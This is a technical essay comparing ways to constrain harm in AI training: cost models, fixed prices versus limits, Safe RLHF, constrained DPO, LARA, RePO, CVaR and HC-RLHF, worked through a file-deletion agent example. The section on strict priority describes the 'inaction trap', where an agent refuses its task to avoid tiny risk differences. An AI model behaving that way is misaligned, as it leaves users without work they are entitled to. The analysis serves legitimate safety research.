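Cost scores still contain some information about severity. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, annotators graded the safety of answers on a short scale, and answers with worse grades tended to get higher cost scores. The zero point also fell between the grades that annotators considered safe and those they considered unsafe. The model could have learned to reflect severity from rankings of several unsafe answers to the same question, and from its earlier training. So a cost model may well give the deletion a higher score than the rude reply. But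 a short scale of grades can't show whether the difference between the scores is large enough.

On the disk task, the cost model doesn't account for the size of a loss, because annotators would label a run unsafe whether it destroyed 100 units of data or 10,000. It accounts for permanence only if annotators label a deletion safe when the agent can restore the files. The rarity of accidents affects training only if some occur in the policy's own runs, because the average cost depends on how often those runs go wrong.

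### Where the size of harm could come from

Graded labels are the simplest addition. *PKU-SafeRLHF* sorts harmful answers into three levels. Minor harm is slight, and people can deal with it themselves. Moderate harm can seriously injure an individual and requires help from professionals or the government. Severe harm affects whole groups and requires national or international resources to repair. By these definitions, destroying the only copy of one person's life's work could never count as severe, so an agent developer would need different levels.

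The levels would also need numbers, perhaps 1, 100 and 10,000 units. Mistaking a severe harm for a moderate one would then make the penalty a hundred times too small. This is a realistic concern, because the model Ji and colleagues trained to assign the levels was right 85% of the time overall but identified only 64% of the severe cases. Their cost model's loss uses only the safe and unsafe labels, not the levels.

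Money gives a finer scale. A payment to the wrong account has an obvious cost, and a company can estimate the orders it lost while its shop was offline. When there is no invoice, developers can use the cost of recovery time. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour can restore a deleted database from its backup in half an hour, the deletion costs $50, but if the company has to rebuild the database from paper records over 500 hours, it costs $50,000. Recovery time therefore reflects how permanent the damage is as well as its size, and developers can measure it by attempting the repair in a test environment. It doesn't work for losses that can't be repaired, such as family photographs with no backup. The developer would have to ask the owner what those were worth, for instance with the gambles described earlier.

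A cost model trained directly on such figures would learn mostly from the few largest losses. Predicting the logarithm of the loss is more stable, but the developer must convert the prediction back before penalising the policy, or the penalty for a loss of 10,000 units would be only four times the penalty for a loss of 10. Even then, the converted prediction can be far too low when the model is uncertain. If a folder is equally likely to hold data worth 10 units or 10,000, the average loss is 5,005. The average of the logarithms (to base 10) is 2.5, which converts back to only 316. It would be safer to predict the probability of each level of loss and calculate the average from those probabilities.

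### Changing the trade-off without new labels

Even if they don't record the size of a harm, separate scores let a developer change the balance between helpfulness and safety after labelling, just by changing the weight or the limit. With one overall preference, each label already reflects the annotator's view of that balance, so a developer who later wants a more cautious agent has to pay for new labels.

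*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) avoids reinforcement learning. Its method starts with a trained reward model and a trained cost model. It scores both responses in each existing pair by R − λC, where R is the reward, C is the cost and λ is the weight on cost, and generates new preference labels from the scores. DPO then trains the policy on these labels. If the policy's average cost is over the limit, λ rises and the process repeats.

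Suppose a fast trajectory on the disk task has a reward of 10 and a cost of 5, and a careful one has a reward of 9 and a cost of −2. With λ at 0.1, the fast trajectory scores 9.5 and the careful one 9.2, so the fast one is more likely to win. Raising λ to 0.4 changes the scores to 8 and 9.8, which makes the careful one more likely to win without anyone having to look at the pair again.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with ordinary DPO and with the model from the first round of Safe RLHF, using a limit of 0 on the average cost:

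| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| Ordinary DPO | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Safe RLHF, first round | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |

Ordinary DPO made answers more helpful and slightly more harmful. Constrained DPO with λ set to 0.4 kept most of the gain in reward and met the limit. The costs of its individual answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16.70, so many were probably still on the harmful side of zero. The comparison with Safe RLHF is less informative, because that model started from the older Alpaca-7B, while the others started from Llama 2. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) keeps the separate cost model but requires the policy to meet its limit with high statistical confidence.

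A more recent method leaves the language model unchanged. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, call it LARA. In its simplest form, the model writes 20 answers to a question and the system returns the one with the highest R − λC. To choose λ, they generated 20 answers to each of 2,000 questions. Raising λ can only lower the expected cost or leave it unchanged, so a simple search finds the smallest λ that meets the limit. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, they found:

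| Limit on average cost | λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No value works | – |

The developer can move between these rows without retraining anything. The last rows show how much the developer gives up for caution when the model rarely writes anything safer. Safe RLHF, which does retrain the model, still gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness in the tests.

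An agent couldn't use LARA in quite this form, because it can't carry out 20 attempts and keep the best one if any attempt might permanently delete a user's files. It could propose 20 next actions and run only the one with the best score. The cost model would then have to judge each action before anyone knew its outcome, which is much harder than judging a finished trajectory.

The LARA experiments also suggest that AI judges have trouble separating helpfulness from harmlessness. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate reward and cost models. GPT-4o-mini's ratings also barely changed as λ varied. This is a reason for some caution about Dai and colleagues' comparison with fixed weights, which used GPT-4 as the judge.

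Chittepu and colleagues set the limit at −4 for the Llama model and at +0.8 for a Qwen model of similar size, because the Llama model's answers already had low costs before any adjustment. Neither number corresponds to an amount of money, a recovery time or a quantity of lost data. A developer who wanted to allow an average loss of at most 1 unit per task could not work out the limit from the cost scores alone.

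## A price on harm compared with a limit on harm

Suppose a developer can measure harm in the same units as reward and must choose between a fixed price, λ, on each unit of harm and a limit on average harm. Each limit corresponds to some price, but that price depends on the tasks the agent receives. On the disk task, a limit can make the agent too reckless at one level of risk and too cautious at another.

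### The constrained decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts over many steps. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward for each state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more further scores, each with its own limit. With a single harm score, the problem is:

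maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ limit

The usual way to solve it is to combine the two parts in one expression, the Lagrangian:

average reward − λ × (average cost − limit)

The multiplier λ can't be negative, so a policy gains from the last term when it is under the limit and loses when it is over. For any λ, the highest value of this expression is therefore at least the best reward available within the limit. The developer looks for the λ that makes this upper bound as low as possible. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* shows that under suitable conditions the lowest bound equals the best reward exactly. There is then no duality gap, and this λ is the price that matches the limit.

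On the disk task, acting at once has a reward of 10 and an average cost of 10,000q, where q is the risk, while checking first has a reward of 9 and no cost. If q is 1 in 1,000 and the limit on average cost is 5, the highest value of the Lagrangian is 10 when λ is 0, 9.5 when λ is 0.1 and 14 when λ is 1. The lowest upper bound on average reward within the limit is therefore 9.5. An agent that acts at once in half of its runs and checks first in the rest reaches this bound, with an average cost of exactly 5.

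### Limits on the disk task

The next table shows the best policy within the limit for several combinations of risk and limit. Values are after subtracting losses.

| Risk q | Limit on average loss | Best policy within the limit | Its value | Best value available | Matching price λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00008 | 0.5 | Act in 62.5% of runs | 9.125 | 9.2, by always acting | 1.25 |
| 0.0004 | 5 | Always act | 6 | 9, by always checking | 0 |
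| 0.001 | 5 | Act in 50% of runs | 4.5 | 9, by always checking | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 5 | Act in 5% of runs | 4.05 | 9, by always checking | 0.01 |

At a risk of 0.0004, always acting at once loses 4 units per run on average. That is within the limit of 5, so training doesn't discourage it, even though it only saves the user a delay worth 1 unit, for a net loss of 3 units per run. At a risk of 0.00008, acting at once loses 0.8 units on average, which is less than the delay would lose, so it is the right choice. But a limit of 0.5 prevents the agent from doing it every time.

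A price of 1 gives the right choice at every level of risk, but a limit of 1 does not. The limit lets the agent act at once in every run only when q is at most 1 in 10,000, which is the correct threshold. Above that threshold, the agent still acts at once as often as the limit allows. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, it would do so in 10% of runs, for a value of 8.1 instead of 9. A limit of 0 would prevent this, but the agent would then check even at a risk of 1 in 100,000, where acting at once is worth 9.9.

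### Why the matching price changes

When a limit forces the agent to act in only some runs, the matching price makes acting and checking equally good:

10 − λ × 10,000q = 9

λ = 1 / (10,000q)

The price therefore falls as the risk rises. An agent facing a risk of 1 in 100 gives each unit of lost data a tenth of the weight that an agent facing a risk of 1 in 1,000 gives it. This is because the multiplier measures the extra reward the agent could earn if the limit rose by one unit. When acting is more dangerous, one more unit of permitted loss allows less additional action.

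The price also depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose half of the disk tasks have a risk of 1 in 100,000 and the other half 1 in 1,000, and the agent can tell them apart. With a limit of 0.05, the agent acts on every low-risk task and checks on every high-risk one. This is the ideal policy, and any price between 0.1 and 10 would also produce it.

If low-risk tasks rise to 90% of the total, acting on all of them would cost 0.09 units on average, so the agent can act on only 56% of them, and the matching price is 10. If they fall to 10%, they use only 0.01 units of the allowance. The agent spends the rest by acting on about 0.4% of the high-risk tasks, and the matching price is 0.1. The matching price differs by a factor of 100 between these cases, although the value of the data has not changed. A developer who uses a limit has to reset it whenever the mix of tasks changes, while a price of 1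 stays correct.

### Why the best policy may have to randomise

With a price of 0.1 and a risk of 1 in 1,000, acting at once scores 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 9, the same as checking or any mixture of the two. Always acting therefore ties for the highest score, but its average loss is 10, twice the limit. If the developer raises the price slightly, the best policy is always to check, and if they lower it slightly, the best policy is always to act, so no fixed price makes acting half the time the only best policy.

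Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right price on harm is enough without a limit. Scalarisation means combining several scores into a single number. An ordinary decision process always has a policy that never randomises and is best from every starting state. Szepesvári gives a two-state example in which, once a limit is added, the best policy has to randomise and depends on the starting state.

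In the left state, the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or move right. Moving earns 1 unit of reward but counts as −1 on a second score, whose average across runs must not fall below 0. A run that begins in the right state earns 1 on both reward and the second score. Only the first step counts. If every run begins in the left state, the agent must always stay. If three-quarters of runs begin there, it should move in a third of those runs, and if half do, it should always move. The best behaviour in the left state therefore depends on how often runs begin in the right state.

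The same would happen with a computer agent. With a limit of 5 and a risk of 1 in 1,000, the agent acts immediately on half of its disk tasks. If it also gets an equal number of harmless calendar tasks, the average loss over all tasks halves, so it can act immediately on every disk task and stay within the limit.

In theory, the agent needs to randomise in only a few states. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that an agent with K limits on long-run average costs never needs to randomise in more than K states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves a similar result for problems in which later rewards count for less. An agent with one limit on harm therefore needs to randomise in at most one state.

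Szepesvári points out that randomising raises questions of accountability and makes decisions harder to reproduce and explain. Some randomness is normal, since language-model agents already sample their actions, but few users who lost files would accept that the agent skipped a known safety check because it was allowed to skip half of them. A developer could insist on a policy that never randomises. This would help on the disk task, since the agent would always check at a risk of 1 in 1,000. But in larger problems, even finding out whether any such policy meets the limits can take an impractical amount of computation.

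Training may also fail to find the right mixture. Szepesvári simulated a problem in which the best policy takes an action exactly half the time. The policy slowly settled at one half when the multiplier adjusted much faster than the policy, but it kept swinging between always and never taking the action when the policy adjusted faster. According to Szepesvári, nearly all published methods with two such speeds had the policy adjust faster. On the disk task, a developer who saved the final policy from a run that swings this way might get an agent that always checks or one that always acts, depending on when training stopped.

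### Can one number express every goal?

The difference between prices and limits is part of a wider dispute. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. In the 2021 paper "Reward is Enough", David Silver, Sutton and two colleagues went further and argued that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence. They said one number can represent weighted combinations of several objectives, and they preferred a general method to special ones for particular kinds of goal because a general solution covers the special cases.

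In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that a single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with only one item. An agent that learns about each objective separately can also adapt quickly if people change their minds about how to balance the objectives. They consider a single reward too dangerous for highly capable systems, even if it would work. They also object that weighted sums can't select some reasonable compromises.

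Suppose, for example, that the agent in the disk task can also skim the file names without asking the user. Acting at once has a risk of 1 in 1,000, and skimming has a reward of 9.4 and an average loss of 5. If the limit on average loss is 5, an agent that can't randomise should skim, because checking earns only 9 and acting at once breaks the limit. But no price makes skimming the best option. At a price of 0.1 per unit of loss, skimming scores 8.9, while acting at once and checking both score 9. Checking scores highest at any higher price, and acting at once scores highest at any lower price.

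This is a gap in what prices can express, but it isn't clear that it's worth filling here. If lost data is priced at its full value, skimming is worth 4.4 and checking is worth 9. An agent that can randomise doesn't need to skim either, since acting half the time earns 9.5 for the same average loss as skimming.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider rewards that depend only on the current state and action. They prove that such a reward can rank all policies in the same order as a goal with several objectives only if the goal is equivalent to a weighted sum of those objectives. Such a reward therefore can't express a limit on harm, except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy already meets the limit.

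The disk task shows why. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 and with a limit of 5, policies get better as the share of runs in which the agent acts rises to half. Policies with a higher share break the limit, so they rank below all those that keep to it. With a price, a policy's value rises steadily, falls steadily or stays the same as that share increases, so it can't rise and then fall.

The same paper also gives Silver and his colleagues some support. Skalse and Abate show that for any single policy that doesn't randomise or depend on the past, some reward makes it the best one. A developer who already knows the right policy can therefore express it as a reward. Skalse and Abate think the ranking of policies matters more, because training on a complex task rarely finds the best policy and the reward also has to rank imperfect ones well.

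For irreversible actions, I would put less weight on this dispute than either side does.

### Two axioms that a limit breaks

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask what a person's preferences must be like for a single reward to represent them. They start from the same four conditions that Whitfill and Slocum assume, which they call axioms, and add a fifth about how preferences carry over from one step to the next. They prove that a reward based only on the latest step can represent the preferences if and only if all five hold, and a computer has checked the proof. Two of the axioms matter for limits:

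- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

In their example, an agent chooses left (L) or right (R) twice. The goal is to maximise the average reward while keeping the average of a second score at 0 or above.

| Choices | Reward | Second score |
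|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

To test independence, let A be an even gamble between RL and RR, and let B be LL. A has an average reward of 0.5 and a second score of 0, so it meets the limit. B has a reward of 1 but fails the limit with a second score of −1, so A is better. Mixing A evenly with RR gives a reward of 0.25 and a second score of 0.5, while mixing B evenly with RR gives a reward of 0.5 and a second score of 0. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the mixture with B is better and the preference has reversed.

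The example for continuity keeps A and makes B an even gamble between LR and RR, which meets the limit with a reward of 0. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* uses RR as the worst option, C, and treats RR as breaking the limit, but RR meets the limit according to the paper's table. The example works if C is LR. If a gamble between A and C has any chance of C, its second score is below 0 and it is worse than B. If it has no chance of C, it is just A, which is better than B. No gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B, so continuity fails.

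The same reversal occurs in the disk task. With a risk of 1 in 1,000 and a limit of 5 units, an owner who follows the limit prefers an agent that always checks to one that always acts. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent gets the disk task or a harmless calendar task. Always acting then loses 5 units on average, which is within the limit, so the owner prefers the agent that always acts. If the coin lands on the disk task, the owner again prefers the agent that always checks.

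One reading is that the limit is irrational. Nothing about the files has changed, and the fact that the agent might have received a calendar task is no reason to risk them. An owner with these preferences would approve a plan before the toss and want to abandon it afterwards.

The other reading is that the axioms are too strong. A company can reasonably care about its total exposure, so whether one risk is acceptable depends on the other risks it is taking. Some people also refuse to trade certain harms for any amount of something else, which violates the continuity axiom. The mathematician Melvin Hausner developed a theory without that axiom in 1953. Bowling and colleagues conclude only that limits don't always fit their account of goals.

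The argument that limits are irrational seems stronger for ordinary losses. A company that fears bankruptcy can treat it as an outcome with its own very large cost, and its preferences can then satisfy independence. A limit on the average loss is a poor substitute because it does not distinguish a small chance of ruin from a steady run of minor losses with the same average.

### Strict priority for safety

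A developer who thinks no benefit justifies harm can give safety strict priority. The agent first finds the policies with the lowest expected harm, then uses reward only to choose among them. This is also called lexicographic ordering, because a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match.

Strict priority avoids the free allowance that a limit gives, but it lets any difference in risk, however small, outweigh any benefit. If checking first carries no risk, the agent checks whenever q is above zero, whether the benefit is one unit or a million. It would do the same under SafeDPO's infinite penalty.

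In practice, checking isn't perfectly safe either. Listing the files on a failing disk might make it fail completely. If refusing the task carries even slightly less risk, the agent refuses regardless of the reward, because reward matters only when two policies have exactly equal risk, and real policies almost never do. This is an extreme case of the inaction trap, in which an agent avoids penalties by ceasing to do its task. Errors in the cost model make this worse, since a meaningless difference in the fourth decimal place can determine what the agent does.

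Vamplew and colleagues note that no single number can represent strict priority in general, and Skalse and Abate prove this for the rewards they study. But a high price can approximate it. On the disk task, a price above 100,000 makes the agent check whenever the risk is at least one in a billion. The developer could also treat all risks below some small level as equal, which avoids the refusals but turns strict priority back into a limit.

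### A fixed penalty above the threshold

The fixed penalty in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, which applies only above a threshold, combines a price with a limit. The policy maximises:

average reward − λ × max(average cost − limit, 0)

According to the paper, the drawback of adjusting multipliers is that their guarantees apply to an average over the policies produced during training, and developers can't sensibly average the parameters of a large model.

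On the disk task, this penalty can make a mixture of acting and not acting the single best policy, which a plain price can't. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 and with a limit of 5, the agent gains by acting more often until it acts in half of its runs. Beyond that point, each extra act earns 1 unit and adds 10λ to the penalty, so any λ above 0.1 makes the agent stop there. A λ above 0.2 would enforce a limit of 5 at every level of risk. The fixed penalty also has the same faults as the limit, so at a risk of 0.0004 the agent still acts every time.

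Under the paper's guarantee, if no reward is larger than R_max in size, a multiplier λ of at least R_max / ε keeps the average cost within ε of the limit. The proof assumes that the best policy within the limit has a reward of at least 0, but the theorem doesn't include this condition. Without this assumption, the guarantee can fail. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1, the limit is 0 and ε is 1, so a λ of 1 should be enough. A safe policy with a reward of −1 and a cost of 0 scores −1. A harmful policy with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1.5 scores −0.5. Training picks the harmful policy, which exceeds the limit by 1.5 instead of the promised maximum of 1.

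Doubling the multiplier to 2R_max / ε repairs the proof. In the example, the harmful policy then scores −2 and loses. The repaired guarantee still covers only the average cost measured by the cost model, and it assumes that training finds the best policy. It also leaves out the KL penalty that the method adds during training to keep the policy near its starting point.

The experiments don't test the guarantee directly, because the researchers chose a moderate λ by trial and error and didn't use R_max. With λ fixed at 30, every answer they plotted was within the safety threshold, including answers to jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request. But many answers became much less helpful. When λ varied between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreak prompts stayed over the threshold. The fixed λ was also larger, so the comparison doesn't show that fixing λ made the answers safer.

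Rare accidents cause another difficulty, because training has to estimate the average loss from a batch of runs. If the agent always acts at a risk of 0.0004, about 96% of batches of 100 runs contain no accident and get no penalty. A batch with one accident has an average loss of 100, which is 95 over the limit of 5. Across all batches the penalty averages 3.8λ per run, although the true average loss is only 4 and should get no penalty. With λ at 1, the agent would learn to check, which is the right decision, but only because the noise makes the limit act almost like a price of 1.

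A developer can also use this formula to choose between finished answers, as LARA does with R − λC. The formula then penalises each answer only for its own excess cost. With ten answers to choose from, more than 90% of the results were safe, compared with about 60% for Safe RLHF. For an agent, this would mean a limit on each proposed action, so harmless calendar tasks could no longer offset risky deletions.

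### Why developers may still want a limit

Limits have practical advantages that the disk calculations don't show, because those calculations assume everyone knows what the data is worth. People often find it easier to say what they will tolerate than to name an exchange rate. Szepesvári gives the example of a robot that must maintain a certain success rate while running cheaply and smoothly. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained RL*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues observe that agents trained on a reward often behave in ways nobody foresaw, so they use constraints to specify the required behaviour directly.

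A ceiling also lets people agree on a rule when they disagree about how bad a harm would be. Suppose a company's finance team values a customer database at 10,000 units and its lawyers value it at 1 million. To save one unit of delay, the finance team would accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing the database, and the lawyers at most 1 in 1 million. They might still agree that the agent should lose no more than one database in a million tasks.

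An auditor can check a limit without knowing anything about the reward. If the limit is 1 unit per task and the agent completes 100,000 tasks in a year, its recorded losses should total no more than about 100,000 units. A price gives the auditor no such total, because an agent trained with the correct price might lose 0.1 units per task or 0.9, depending on how risky its tasks were.

A limit on harm also works the same way when the reward model is rescaled. Suppose a new version doubles every reward, so that acting at once scores 20 and checking scores 18. With the price still at 1, the agent now acts at any risk below 1 in 5,000, twice the previous threshold. Under a limit on losses, its behaviour would not change. This is a considerable advantage when rewards are learned from preference comparisons, because the scale of those rewards has no fixed meaning. Rescaling the cost model would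 change how much risk a limit allows, so the advantage is greatest when the cost is something people can count, such as money or hours of recovery time.

When reward and cost share a unit, the limit can be checked by seeing whether the multiplier is close to 1. With a limit of 5 and a risk of 1 in 1,000, the multiplier is 0.1, so the agent treats a loss of 10,000 units as if it were 1,000, and the limit is too loose. With a limit of 0.5 and a risk of 0.00008, the multiplier is 1.25, so the limit is slightly too tight.

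A developer can also use a price and a limit together. The price discourages harm below the limit, and the limit caps the damage if the price is too low. Suppose the developer mistakenly sets the price at 0.1 and the risk is 0.0008. With the price alone, the agent would act every time and cause an average loss of 8 units. Adding a limit of 5 would reduce that loss to 5 units, though the correct price would have reduced it to zero.

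## Average limits and rare disasters

A limit on average harm can allow a few terrible episodes (complete runs of a task) as long as most are harmless. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, so it meets a limit of 25, although one episode in ten has a cost four times that limit.

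The next table compares three policies with the same average cost. In the last one, the agent always acts immediately on the disk task, at a risk of 1 in 1,000.

| Policy | Average cost | Chance of a cost above 25 | Average of the worst 10% | Average of the worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units in every run | 10 | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 100 units in 1 run in 10 | 10 | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| 10,000 units in 1 run in 1,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 100 | 10,000 |

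A Lagrange multiplier responds only to the average, so it would put the same price on harm for all three.

Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, trained 175 policies for simulated robots, and 18 of them met the budget on average but exceeded it in their worst 5% of episodes. Most combinations of method and task didn't show this pattern. The figures give only a rough idea of how often this happens, because each policy had 20 test episodes, so its worst 5% was a single episode.

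### Safe answers that offset unsafe ones

The problem gets worse when costs can be negative, as in Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF, which limits the average cost instead of the cost of every answer. If one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, so the policy meets a limit of 0 even though the second answer is unsafe. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*.

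Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces negative costs with zero before taking the average. Leaving out the usual KL term, the policy maximises:

average reward − λ × average of max(cost, 0)

The two answers now have an average penalised cost of 2.5, and making the safe one safer can't reduce it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* also takes a maximum with zero, but only after averaging, so the same two answers would get no penalty. RePO's λ rises whenever the policy gives unsafe answers, until it reaches a cap, and it never falls.

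Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two language models:

| Model | Training | Average cost | Safe answers, by the cost model | Safe answers, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Instruction-following only | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
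| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

In the Llama model trained with Safe RLHF, this offsetting left the average cost well below zero even though the cost model rated 23% of the answers unsafe. RePO did better without lowering the reward model's helpfulness scores. GPT-4's ratings are the more independent evidence, since both methods trained against the cost model. Peng and colleagues credit the improvement to removing the negative costs, but RePO's λ can only rise, which also increases the penalty on harm, and they didn't test the two changes separately.

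RePO would help less on the disk task because costs there are never negative, so replacing negative costs with zero changes nothing. RePO then becomes a penalty on harm that rises for as long as accidents occur. With a cap of 10, the agent would eventually check at any risk above 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too strict.

### Limits on probability and on the worst cases

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe several alternatives to an average limit. The strictest applies at every step, such as a maximum torque for a robot arm, and developers often enforce it with a separate filter that blocks actions. A probability limit is looser:

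probability of failure ≤ δ

Developers can train with this limit using existing methods. If entering a failure state costs 1 and everything else costs 0, the average cost per run is the probability of failure.

On the disk task, a δ of 1 in 10,000 lets the agent always act at once when the risk is no higher than the correct threshold. But the limit would be the same if the data were worth only 100 units, when the agent should accept a risk of up to 1 in 100. A probability limit depends on the size of a loss only in whether the loss counts as a failure. In the table of three policies, losing 10,000 units in 1 run in 1,000 would therefore count as safer than losing 100 units in 1 run in 10.

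Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does take account of size. It is the average cost of the worst fraction α of runs:

CVaR = (1/α) × ∫ Q(u) du, for u from 1 − α to 1

Here Q(u) is the cost that a share u of episodes doesn't exceed. With 100 episodes and an α of 10%, CVaR is the average cost of the ten most costly episodes. Some papers state the confidence level instead of α, so "CVaR at 95%" means the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes.

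CVaR is less useful than it sounds when disasters are rarer than α. If every run costs either nothing or 10,000 units, and disasters make up less than a fraction α of runs, the worst fraction contains all of the disasters and some harmless runs. The formula then simplifies to:

CVaR = average cost / α

A limit of 50 on the worst 10% of disk tasks therefore has the same effect as a limit of 5 on the average. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, the agent could still act at once in half of its runs. If the agent always acts, CVaR equals the full 10,000 units only when α is 1 in 1,000 or smaller. A developer who wants to control rare disasters this way needs to know roughly how rare they are before choosing α.

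### Requiring confidence in the average

A developer also has to estimate the average cost from a sample, and the estimate may be too low. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* addresses this with a method called HC-RLHF, which aims for:

probability that the returned model's true average cost is within the limit ≥ 1 − δ

With δ at 0.1, at most one attempt in ten should return a model that is over the limit. HC-RLHF works as follows:

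1. Split the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Train the policy under a stricter limit, which applies to the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation.
3. Run the trained policy on the test set and calculate an upper bound on its average cost.
4. Return the policy if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model.

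The upper bound in the third step comes from Student's t-test:

upper bound = sample average + t × standard deviation / √(number of test prompts)

The researchers trained Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B with HC-RLHF and compared the results with Safe RLHF. An AI judge compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts. For Llama, the judge rated HC-RLHF's answer more helpful on 55 prompts and less helpful on 30. It rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful on 46 prompts and more harmful on 29. The results for Qwen2.5-3B were similar.

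To test the guarantee, the researchers ran HC-RLHF 30 times on the smallest model with δ at 0.1, and it never returned a model over the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, there would be only a 4% chance of 30 successes. However, the runs used resampled versions of the same data, so they were not fully independent. In a separate test with Llama, each method had only one attempt at each of five limits from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12.

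The limits are harder to interpret in HC-RLHF than in Safe RLHF because HC-RLHF's cost model uses only the ranking loss, so its scores have no natural zero.

The t-test is also unreliable for rare disasters, because it assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution. Suppose the limit on average loss is 1 unit, and an agent always acts immediately, with a 1 in 5,000 risk of disaster and an average loss of 2 units. A test set of 4,000 runs, the size used in the experiments, has a 45% chance of containing no disasters. The sample average and standard deviation are then both zero, so the upper bound is zero and the agent passes. This 45% chance of wrongly passing the agent exceeds the 10% maximum failure rate that the test is supposed to guarantee.

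The paper's appendix offers Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that doesn't assume a normal distribution but requires a known range of possible costs. If costs run from 0 to 10,000, the bound after 4,000 clean runs is about 170 units. Lowering the bound to 1 unit would take about 115 million clean runs.

### Comparing whole distributions of cost

Chittepu and colleagues replace the average limit with a comparison between the new policy's whole distribution of costs and that of a reference policy. Their method is called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), after first-order stochastic dominance. In this setting, dominance means that the new policy is no more likely than the reference to exceed any given cost:

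Q_new(u) ≤ Q_ref(u), for every u between 0 and 1

This condition is demanding. Suppose the reference agent loses 10,000 units in 1 run in 1,000. A new agent that loses the same amount in 1 run in 2,000 meets the condition. One that loses 15,000 units in 1 run in 2,000 doesn't, even though its average loss is lower than the reference agent's. However, the condition is easier to meet if the reference agent often causes disasters.

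The constraint that RAD uses in training is different:

average over u of max(Q_ref(u) − Q_new(u), 0) ≥ κ

This adds up the improvements over the reference but ignores any worsening, so it doesn't enforce dominance. Suppose the reference has a cost of 20 in every run, while the new policy has a cost of 0 in 99% of runs and 10,000 in the other 1%. The improvements average 19.8, which passes the κ of 10 used in the experiments, even though the average cost has risen from 20 to 100.

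RAD can also give more weight to the worst runs, and one version uses the weights that define CVaR, but this doesn't fix the problem. In the same example, the weighted improvement over the worst 10% of runs is 18, which still passes, even though the average cost of those runs has risen from 20 to 1,000.

The paper's guarantee covers this gap with a condition: the cost measure falls by at least κ if no part of the distribution gets worse. Chittepu and colleagues expect the worsened part to shrink towards zero during training, but their results report improvements minus deteriorations as a single figure, so they don't confirm it. A constraint that did enforce dominance would limit the deteriorations directly:

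average over u of max(Q_new(u) − Q_ref(u), 0) ≤ 0

The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, with seven choices of weights for RAD and three training runs for each. The baselines were the starting model and Safe RLHF with a limit of −10. According to the trained cost model, 55% of the starting model's answers were safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. RAD with CVaR weights reached 97%, and four other versions scored between 94% and 96%. The remaining two scored below Safe RLHF, with 92% for equal weights and 88% for weights concentrated on a single point of the distribution.

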